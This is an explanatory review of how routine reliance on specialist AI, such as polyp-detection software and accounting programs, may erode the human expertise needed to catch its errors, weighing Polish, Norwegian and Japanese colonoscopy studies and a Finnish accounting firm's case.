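# Loss of the human expertise needed to check specialist AI

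## What it takes to check a specialist AI

A specialist AI is built for one narrow task, such as finding polyps in the bowel or predicting the shape of a protein. Some of these systems now do their task better than the people who used to do it, but they still make mistakes that somebody has to find. Researchers in medicine, aviation and other fields worry that relying on such systems daily weakens the skills needed to find those mistakes.

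A colonoscopy shows why a specialist AI can be hard to check. The doctor pulls a camera back through the colon and watches a screen for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Software analyses the same video and draws a box around anything that resembles one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous polyp) in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. But when the camera passes a fold in the bowel wall and no box appears, the screen looks the same whether the fold is clean or the software has missed a polyp. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns clinicians not to treat a missing alert as evidence that disease is absent.

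To settle the matter, the doctor needs evidence that doesn't come from the software, so running the video through it again would not help. The doctor could wash the fold and examine it with a trained eye, or ask for the opinion of a colleague who has not seen the boxes. An audit, in this sense, uses evidence from outside an AI to check whether its outputs are right.

The reference standard is the best available evidence of the right answer. For a polyp that the doctor removes, it is the pathologist's report on the tissue. If nobody notices a polyp, the pathologist has no tissue to examine, so pathology can reveal the software's false alarms but not its misses. Misses become known only if somebody looks again or a cancer appears later.

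Examining an image oneself does not guarantee an independent check either, because the AI may already have influenced where one looks. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and its designers deliberately over-represented AI errors in the test set, so the size of the drop may differ in a real clinic.

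If an AI misses a share *m* of cancers, and its human reader finds a share *c* of those misses, then together they miss *m* × (1 − *c*) of all cancers. If *m* is 10%, a drop in *c* from 71% to 39% raises the number missed from about 3 in every 100 cancers to about 6. The quantity to protect is therefore *c*, rather than the reader's overall accuracy. A reader who is less accurate than the AI can still have a high *c* if the two tend to miss different cancers, but one who is just as accurate and misses the same cancers is nearly useless as a check.

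### Single cases and long runs

The doctor at the screen is doing case-level review, in which a human expert judges the AI's outputs one by one. A hospital can also do outcome-based monitoring, where analysts compare many of the AI's outputs with what later turned out to be true. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report for one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer watching aggregate results for signs that the system has drifted.

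These activities call on different skills. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that picked out patients for additional care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. Less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm passed over many Black patients who needed help. A doctor looking at one patient's score could not have seen this. The auditors found it in the records of 49,618 patients, which required statistics and good health data. They did not have to predict anything better than the algorithm did, but they had to choose the right outcome to check it against. The algorithm was accurate about spending, so a monitor who compared its scores with spending would have approved it.

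Monitoring outcomes comes too late to protect the current patient, and it works poorly where outcomes arrive slowly or experts dispute them. Case-level review can stop an individual error before it does harm. Gaube and colleagues note that its success depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can identify it and whether a useful intervention is available. The worry about lost expertise is mostly about the overseer's ability to identify errors.

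### Four ways the human check can fail

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, separate four risks that people often run together.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had. For example, an endoscopist is deskilled if they could reliably spot flat polyps before they began using an AI detector, but no longer can after some years of having it mark polyps for them. The evidence for deskilling is unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task with the AI switched off.

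Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work people learn it from. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of trainees for whom AI always produces the first differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. These trainees get no practice drawing one up.

Mis-skilling means learning a machine's errors as if they were correct. If an AI that reads lung scans keeps labelling a harmless kind of scar as a tumour, a trainee who learns from its labels will keep making that mistake even without the software.

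Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice and to miss what it fails to flag, even when the person has the skill to do better. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had scripted the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real products are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so these results show that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias but are a poor guide to how often they go wrong at work. The problem may not be limited to advice from machines. In another experiment Sánchez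 cites, bad advice did about as much damage when physicians believed it came from a human expert.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can be useless for another. Regular practice with the AI off is the obvious treatment for deskilling, but in never-skilling the trainee has no skill to refresh. A teaching hospital must instead set aside real cases for trainees to work through before they see the AI's answer. For mis-skilling, extra practice could make matters worse if the feedback still comes from the faulty AI, so the learner needs correction from a reference standard. Practice also does little for automation bias in a radiologist whose skill is intact. A more promising remedy is to have the radiologist commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's. General instruction about AI does not look like a dependable substitute for these measures. Sánchez reports a trial in which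 erroneous advice from a language model worsened physicians' reasoning, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped a little.

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 papers that deal directly with the subject, found by searching three databases. It also draws on a looser reading of 62 papers, some of them among the 22. It identifies 17 concerns in the 22 papers, ranging from weaker physical examination to an inability to challenge the AI's outputs. Those papers are mostly interview studies, reviews, conceptual analyses and opinion pieces, so the list is a good record of what clinicians and scholars fear but weak evidence that those fears have come true.

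Natali and colleagues report that researchers lack agreed measures and confuse skill erosion with "upskilling inhibition", their term for lost opportunities to acquire new skills. Their own discussion of deskilling contains a related confusion. It describes a 2003 study in which trainee doctors interpreted heart tracings less accurately when a computer had annotated the tracings wrongly. This result is evidence of automation bias and does not show how well those doctors would have done without the computer.

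### Less skill or less effort

Even a clean measurement of unaided performance doesn't show why performance has fallen. Suppose a doctor working without the detector finds fewer polyps than before the clinic bought it. The doctor may have become worse at spotting polyps, or may be as skilled as ever but looking less carefully after getting used to the detector's help. The doctor's working habits may also have changed. Greengrass suggests that a clinician used to step-by-step prompts may keep working in small steps and plan ahead less once the prompts are gone.

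A clinic whose doctors miss polyps when working without AI needs to know whether they are making less effort or have lost skill. If lack of effort is to blame, performance should recover almost at once when doctors know that somebody is scoring the examination, and they may have been withdrawing the camera faster than before. If they have lost skill, trying harder should help only partly, and recovery should take practice. An announced test measures what doctors can do, while quiet monitoring of ordinary work measures what they actually do, so a clinic that runs only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Sánchez found just one direct study of doctors' unaided performance after routine AI use, and that study does not establish whether the cause of the decline was cognitive, behavioural or organisational.

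### Bainbridge's ironies

The underlying argument is older than medical AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made it about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the remaining tasks of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

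Automation removes the practice that both jobs depend on. She noted that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills decay without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. By then, something has usually gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, which takes more than average skill.

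The same is true of knowledge. People recall what they use often, and they build a working understanding of a process by acting on it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Some forty years later, the term "never-skilling" came into medical use for this problem.

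She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. But she noted that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has imagined. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

*Ironies of Automation* is a brief argument that draws on studies of vigilance and process control. It does not measure how fast skill decays or how much practice would prevent the loss. The analogy with specialist AI is also imperfect, since a doctor using a polyp detector still holds the camera and looks at the screen, and so keeps some practice that a plant operator would lose.

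Bainbridge also raised a problem in the paper with preserving human skill as a remedy. If engineers install a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, she asked, on what grounds can the person reject one of them? She called checking such decisions "an impossible task". The mammography results partly answer her, because readers working alone found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed. People can catch a machine's errors when they and the machine miss different cases. But if the machine sees everything that a person sees and more, no amount of practice would overcome her objection.

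### The argument in four steps

Put together, the case for alarm runs as follows.

1. Catching a specialist AI's errors needs independent human skill.
2. Routine use of the AI weakens that skill in the experts who have it.
3. Trainees no longer acquire it.
4. Nothing else can take its place.

If all four hold, an organisation that adopts a specialist AI gradually loses its verification capacity, meaning its people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. It may not notice, because results stay good while the AI is switched on. A formal model of retained skill can help the organisation decide how much of that capacity is worth keeping.

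The evidence on step 2 comes from working experts. After AI entered routine use, Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas than before when they worked without it. An accounting firm learned what its staff could still do when it removed their software. Pilots and nuclear reactor operators work under rules that require practice, so they are a test of whether an organisation can slow or prevent the loss of skill.

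Step 3 concerns trainees in radiology and surgery, where machines do more of the work, and programmers who must learn to find faults in AI-written code. Opinion is divided. Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore told JMIR, a digital-health publisher, that AI can give students instant feedback and far more cases than any single hospital could. Grover, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, considers never-skilling almost inevitable in some areas and thinks the main decision is which skills to let go and which to keep at a safe minimum. Laboratories that read cervical slides are relevant to both steps 2 and 3, because a virus test took away most of the slides that experienced and new readers practised on.

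Steps 1 and 4 can be tested in a different way, by looking at AI systems that outperform every human. Some read things in heart tracings that no cardiologist can, predict protein structures that no biologist could work out by eye, or play Go better than any person. If people can still catch these systems' errors, step 1 is false as a general claim, because catching an error doesn't always require the skill to do the task. Step 4 is the most open to counterexamples because it rules out every substitute, and the audit of the spending-based algorithm already counts against it. Weather forecasting should be the easiest place to find another exception, because every forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather. An exception would be much harder to find among hospital sepsis alerts, because the outcomes come late and doctors disagree about what they were.

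## Colonoscopy without AI after routine use of AI

Sánchez found only one direct study of doctors' unaided performance after routine AI use. It was done in colonoscopy clinics in Poland, where detection got worse. A Norwegian trial and a Japanese study tested for a similar decline and found none. The three studies measured different things at different times, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

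### The procedure and its yardstick

Before a colonoscopy, the patient takes a laxative to empty the bowel. The doctor pushes the camera to the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins, then searches on the way out.

Doctors call the box-drawing software computer-aided detection. It can mark only what the camera shows, so it cannot find a polyp behind a fold that the doctor hasn't opened out.

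The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Clinics can't count missed polyps directly, so they compare doctors who see similar patients and take a low rate as a sign of missed polyps. The measure is crude because a doctor who finds one adenoma and overlooks two more scores the same as one who finds all three.

The rate matters because it correlates with how often patients develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, and with deaths from those cancers (Henry and East, 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*). Henry and East think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely the doctor inspects the bowel.

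They also warn that AI could weaken the link between detection rates and protection from cancer. The extra adenomas found with the software are mostly very small and were already in view, and the value of finding them is unclear. Sánchez reports that the gain in the 685-patient trial described earlier came mainly from adenomas smaller than 10 mm. A given detection rate may therefore indicate less protection when software helped to achieve it. There is little direct evidence on cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference abstract in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it, but much else could have changed between the two periods. This uncertainty is less of a problem for unaided procedures, where a lower detection rate still suggests a less careful search.

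### What happened in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The centres were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. For the trial, the AI processor switched on automatically for some dates and off for others, so patients who came for ordinary diagnostic colonoscopies were examined with or without AI depending on the date.

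The researchers used existing records of those diagnostic patients to compare two groups whose doctors had worked without AI. One group of 795 had their colonoscopies in roughly the three months before installation, and the other group of 648 had theirs on AI-off days in roughly the three months after. The researchers left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, to allow time for the doctors to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

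Before installation, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53–0.89), so the odds of detection were about 31% lower than before. On days in the later period when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3% (186 of 734).

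Doctors did not find the more dangerous growths less often after routine use of AI. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

The study's evidence of a decline comes from an observational comparison between an earlier and a later period. It is commonly misread as a randomised trial of the decline, but chance decided only which of the later dates had AI. The same doctors were still using AI on other patients on other days, yet another common misreading is that detection fell after the clinics took it away. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, a review, places the drop "after discontinuing CADe use" (CADe is computer-aided detection). A 2025 editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*,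 makes the same mistake and adds that the drop was greatest among less experienced doctors, although the study had no inexperienced ones. The timing matters because a doctor who is careless on days without AI, but would recover after a month without it, has a different problem from one who has lost the skill.

### Rival explanations

The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. They were slightly younger (a median of 59 years against 62), which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for the recorded differences barely changed the odds ratio, which was 0.70 before adjustment. But the reason for the examination was not recorded for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could not fully account for differences in it.

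Advanced adenomas and cancers did not become rarer, as they should have if the later patients had been healthier. On the other hand, patients who had any adenomas had an average of 1.9 in both periods. One would expect this if fewer patients had adenomas at all, because doctors who were searching less carefully should also have missed some second and third polyps. But the interval around that comparison extends about a third of an adenoma either way, which is wide enough to hide such an effect.

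Workload is another possible explanation. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to see people on the waiting list. Doctors in a hurry would withdraw the camera faster and find less, with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not check this. The doctors may not have been much busier, though, since many of the extra patients presumably took appointments that would have gone to screening. The suspension may have affected the results more by changing the kind of patient the doctors saw.

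The season also changed, from autumn to winter. A winter dip should recur every year and appear in clinics without AI. The study had no comparison clinics or data from earlier winters, so it can't rule out a seasonal dip.

Loss of skill, the explanation suggested by the word "deskilling", fits the circumstances poorly. The analysed records contain an average of about 39 AI-assisted procedures per doctor. The true number was higher, because the doctors also used AI in some of the screening and early procedures that the researchers left out. It was still small compared with the thousands of colonoscopies they had done without AI, and they kept working without it for about half of their patients. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss the idea that the passage of time affected the results, arguing that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. That argument applies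 equally to a loss of skill from AI.

Their own explanation is closer to a loss of attention. They suggest that people who get used to decision support become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. Attention could begin to lapse within weeks, even in a doctor with decades of practice, and should recover quickly once the doctor no longer expects help.

### Below the old baseline even with AI on

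The 25.3% rate on AI-on days is hard to reconcile with the attention explanation in its simplest form. If the doctors had become less attentive only when the software was off, they should have found adenomas in at least 28.4% of patients when it was on. They should have done better still if the software worked as it had in trials. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which this device raised detection by about a fifth, which would raise a rate of 28.4% to about 34%.

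On AI-on and AI-off days combined, the clinics found adenomas in 331 of 1,382 patients, or 24.0%. So they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients when they had AI about half the time than when they had no AI at all.

Detection rates usually rise after a hospital introduces such software. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 17,604 colonoscopies at a hospital in Wenzhou, China, before and after the hospital equipped every room with AI. The detection rate was 27.3% in the earlier period and 29.5% with AI. Every procedure in the later period used AI, so the Chinese data can't show whether the doctors' own ability changed. They do suggest that something particular to the Polish clinics, or to that winter, held down the detection rate there on days when the AI was on.

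Different patients or a faster pace could have lowered detection on both kinds of day. So could poorer camera work, if doctors had come to rely on the software and stopped checking behind every fold. AI use would then still be the cause, and the boxes could not mark polyps that the camera never showed. The drop on AI-on days could also be due to chance, since the odds ratio compared with the earlier baseline was 0.80, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02. The three-point gap between AI-on and AI-off days is uncertain too. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a range from 1.5 points in favour of working unaided to 7.5 points in favour of AI.

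Based on these figures, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may have worsened doctors' unaided work in many trials of detection software, which would make the software look better than it is. In Poland, a comparison limited to the later period would show a three-point gain from AI but not the six-point fall in unaided detection. The idea is plausible but rests on one uncontrolled comparison. Researchers could test it by checking whether doctors in a trial's unaided arm perform worse than they did before the trial.

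The fall also varied widely between centres and between male and female doctors. Detection dropped by 12.1 points from 39.7% at the centre with the highest starting rate, while the published counts imply a drop of less than one point at the centre with the lowest. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. This probably accounts for some of the large drops, but it should also have raised detection at the two centres that started low, and neither improved.

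The study is reasonable evidence that doctors in these clinics found an adenoma in fewer unaided colonoscopies that winter. It is weak evidence that AI caused this, and even weaker evidence that the doctors had lost any skill.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian outpatient clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. They all worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

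The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whatever its type, rather than the adenoma detection rate. Norway's endoscopy registry already collects the polyp figure, which requires no pathology report. The doctor estimates polyp size by eye against an instrument, which introduces some error.

Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI was introduced, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93 (0.76–1.12), so there was no clear change.

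The detection rate of less experienced doctors rose clearly with AI, from 31.9% to 39.5%, and was 36.3% after the AI was removed. The final rate was higher than the first mainly because doctors with high detection rates did most of the procedures in the final phase. If each doctor had repeated their rate from the first phase, the group would have scored 35.8%. After allowing for differences between doctors, the odds ratio for the final phase compared with the first was only 1.03 (0.79–1.34), which is little evidence of a lasting gain in skill.

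The interval for experienced doctors overlaps with the Polish one, so the two results may be consistent even though they appear to conflict. Both are compatible with an odds ratio of 0.8, which would be a fall of about four percentage points from a starting rate of 28%. The Norwegian trial makes a large loss unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one.

A difference in what the studies counted could matter more. The Polish rate includes adenomas under 5 mm, but the Norwegian rate excludes polyps that small. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so the adenomas they missed were probably small. If so, the Norwegian trial would have missed much of a similar decline. Missing small adenomas would matter less to patients, but it would still be a warning that doctors were looking less carefully.

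The studies also differed in timing, as the Polish doctors were alternating between AI and unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. A lapse of attention would follow this pattern, so it could explain both results.

Lost skill would less easily explain both the Polish and the Norwegian results. The experienced Norwegian doctors performed an average of about 181 procedures each in the AI phase, many more than the 39 per doctor in the Polish records, and they had no scheduled days without AI to keep them in practice. If doctors lose skill because AI leaves them with less practice, the Norwegians should have lost more than the Poles.

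This argument has a gap, because AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and a doctor who ignores the boxes won't become dependent on them. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning. Their final-phase procedures came 17 months after their first-phase ones on average, and improvement over that time could have concealed a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 procedures or fewer in the final phase. The trial had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't separate the effect of the software from that of time.

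### A Japanese hospital with AI in half its rooms

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Equal numbers of patients went to rooms with and without AI, though not at random. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

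The researchers plotted a running tally of each group's results, so that a lasting change in performance would appear as a bend in the line. Doctors whose detection rate had been 25% or more before AI was introduced continued to improve in procedures done without it. Those who had started below 25% neither improved nor declined significantly.

In one respect, this study is more informative about the Polish puzzle than the Norwegian trial is. *Reply to Henry and East*, a 2026 letter from the same group, confirms that the Japanese doctors worked both with and without AI throughout. If switching back and forth were enough to make doctors careless in unaided work, detection should have fallen in the AI-free rooms. Regression to the mean can't explain the good result, since it would have lowered the stronger doctors' detection rates.

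The study could have missed a small harm from AI, because doctors may improve over three years whatever equipment they use. The Polish data show a sudden drop soon after AI was installed, but this study's main outcome was change over time, so it was better suited to finding a gradual decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but points out that the researchers included developers of the software.

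Henry and East also noted that the doctors found more high-grade adenomas and invasive cancers in patients examined without AI. Henry and East suggested that the AI's boxes may draw a doctor's attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's group answered that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors were unlikely to have missed them because of the software. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching had not accounted for.

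The group's explanation seems to account better for the number of cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it. But if it is right, the matching left an important difference between the groups being compared. That weakens comparisons between rooms with and without AI more than it weakens the trend within the rooms without AI.

The difference in high-grade adenomas may be too small to need explaining. The reply gives rates of 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it, but its counts are 79 and 72, which would be 3.4% and 3.1% of 2,356 patients. Perhaps the published percentages are shares of all the lesions found. If so, the additional small adenomas found with AI would have been enough to lower the high-grade percentage in that group.

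| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided procedures | 795 before AI, 648 after its introduction | 1,075 before AI, 1,045 after its removal | 2,356 over three years |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one adenoma |
| AI during the later unaided work | In use on other days | Removed | In use in other rooms |
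| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% | No decline over time |

### Where doctors look

Eye tracking might show whether AI makes doctors less attentive. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people with varying experience as they watched 29 colonoscopy videos, once with boxes drawn by polyp-detection software and once without. The software spotted polyps faster than the viewers did, but it did not make the viewers faster. With the boxes on, they mistook normal bowel lining for polyps more often, and their eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen.

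Less eye movement could mean that people were waiting for a box to appear, or that the boxes saved them some unnecessary searching. Either way, the experiment shows how people look while the software is running. The habit could explain the Polish results only if it carried over to days when the software is off, which Troya and colleagues did not test. Their viewers also watched recordings and did not steer a camera.

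A habit like this could do real damage if it persisted. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial of 400 patients in which some doctors received eye-tracking feedback as they withdrew the camera. Those doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, compared with 39.2% in the group without feedback. Where doctors look can evidently change detection by more than the six points lost in Poland.

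### The letters and the reply

The Polish study prompted several letters to the journal. One of them, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), has the same title as the study and proposes a more favourable interpretation. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend more to others. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching every frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden areas of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

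Reallocation should bring some benefit. If the Polish doctors had used the time they saved to expose more of the bowel, they should have found more on AI-on days than they did before installation. They found less, and they found no more advanced adenomas than before. Any benefit may have been in something the study did not measure, such as better decisions about which polyps to remove, but nothing in the published results supports the favourable interpretation.

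Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular periods of work without it. Separate tracking makes sense because the overall detection rate could stay steady while the unaided rate fell. However, the Polish doctors were already working without AI on about half of their procedures, so if AI did cause the decline, this much unaided work failed to prevent it. Scheduling periods without AI may not be enough unless somebody also scores what the doctors find and tells them the result.

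Two Israeli gastroenterologists, Levartovsky and Kopylov, were more worried about trainees, who might never develop a systematic way of searching. They also raised serrated polyps, which look quite different from ordinary adenomas and can sometimes turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues had not counted one important kind, sessile serrated lesions, in their detection rate. In their published reply, they agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions because spotting them takes more mental effort, but nobody has tested this.

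The reply is more cautious than much of the discussion of the study. Budzyń and his co-authors say that their work generates hypotheses and that better studies must determine whether the effect is real. But they also describe the lower detection rate as appearing "once AI was withdrawn", which may have encouraged the misreading about timing.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has issued guidance without waiting for better evidence. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025), the society advises doctors to become competent at standard endoscopy first and to avoid relying too heavily on AI. It also wants clinics to monitor key performance measures continuously. Experts agreed on the curriculum through a formal process. It is a sensible precaution, but expert agreement can't show that the training prevents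 any loss of skill.

### A trial that would settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. That would be a big improvement on a before-and-after study. However, any lasting effect of AI would carry over into the unaided period for doctors who had used it first.

A stronger design would randomise whole clinics either to install AI now or to wait a year. Researchers would use the waiting clinics to measure how season, workload and changes in patients affect detection without AI. In the clinics with AI, doctors would use it on most days and work unaided on days chosen at random. At the end of the year, the researchers would switch the AI off and measure unaided detection every week, so that they did not miss a brief dip by relying on an average taken months later.

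The researchers would need to record withdrawal times, eye movements and the reason for each examination. They should send every removed polyp to pathology and count small, large and serrated growths separately. In a sample of consenting patients, a second doctor could repeat the examination straight away, without seeing the first doctor's results, to find some of the polyps the first doctor missed.

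To distinguish effort from ability, the researchers could tell the doctors on some days without AI that someone was scoring their work, and say nothing on other days without AI. The doctors would have agreed to this in general terms at the start.

The trial would have to be large. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 unaided procedures in each group, and detecting a fall half that size would take about 3,400. The trial would actually need more procedures than this, because those done by the same doctor tend to have similar results. It would also need many more doctors than the 19 in Poland or the 13 in Norway.

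If doctors had lost skill, the clinics that used AI would perform worse than those still waiting for it, even on days when performance was scored and for some time after the AI was removed. A lapse of attention would not have this effect. If performance fell equally in both groups, AI would not be the cause.

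## An accounting firm that removed its software

The Polish doctors still found polyps without AI, though somewhat less often, and they may not have lost any skill. Skill loss was clearer at a Finnish accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on a program for one routine task. When managers withdrew the program in 2015, the staff found that they no longer knew how to do the work. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) tried to explain how the knowledge could disappear without anybody noticing.

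### The task and the program

The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees and did accounting for other companies. Part of this work was fixed asset management, or tracking the value of long-lived property such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over several years, and accountants call each year's share depreciation.

Finnish companies can record one amount of depreciation in their accounts and another in their tax return. Suppose a company records €20,000 of depreciation on a machine in its accounts this year but claims only €15,000 for tax. Someone has to track the €5,000 difference, because untracked differences pile up over the years until the source of the mismatch is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work. They are also legally responsible for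 it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, notes that misconduct in tax reporting can, in extreme cases, send an accountant to prison.

The program, FAMSyst, took over most of this work. An accountant entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst then calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences between accounts and tax, and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. Its makers updated it whenever the law changed, and users could press a help key to see how it had reached a figure.

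### How the researchers gathered their evidence

The researchers discovered the problem by accident in November 2016, while interviewing 13 accountants and managers at AccComp about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets now that FAMSyst was gone. The researchers then spoke to two people at the company that made the program and to an expert at the national association of accounting firms. They continued interviewing AccComp's staff until 2020. In total, they interviewed 16 people in 25 sessions, for about 25 hours altogether.

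The 2018 paper reports that the firm used FAMSyst for "over a decade", but the 2023 paper, which draws on more interviews, gives seven years, starting in 2008.

### Who noticed, and when

Managers withdrew FAMSyst because they wanted all accounting functions on one standard platform. The new system had no functions specific to fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The managers had not realised how much the old program did. The accountants couldn't tell them, because the program had carried out some steps without their knowledge. One accountant recalled that the firm had left a "luxury feature" out of the new system, and learned only later that this feature allocated the depreciation differences.

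The firm had also appointed one accountant as FAMSyst's "key user", who went to outside training and passed the knowledge on. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. John, the team leader, then began to see how little the others knew.

Balance sheets later stopped matching because nobody had allocated the differences. According to the 2023 paper, the tax agency and clients began asking about the mismatches some months after the switch. According to the 2018 paper, the accountants noticed the problem themselves, after about a year by one person's recollection. The accountants had left out a step they didn't know existed, so rereading their spreadsheets would not have revealed the error.

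Carol, who ran the unit, discovered the gap by asking an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, which any manager could have done during the previous seven years. The accountant replied that the numbers came from the FAMSyst report.

### How the loss fed on itself

The 2023 paper describes the loss as a set of feedback loops that start with a tedious and difficult task. Accountants can ease the burden by getting better at the task, which takes long and attentive practice, or by handing it to a program, which brings immediate relief. At AccComp the program worked so well that the accountants stopped practising.

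The accountants first stopped paying attention to the steps. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years, said she could relax because she didn't have to check whether she was doing the work correctly. The accountants rarely pressed the help key.

They also stopped keeping up with the rules. Amy, a colleague, often tuned out during internal training because FAMSyst's makers would build any change in the law into the program. Their inattention to the steps probably made this worse, since a new rule about allocating differences means little to someone who doesn't know that step exists.

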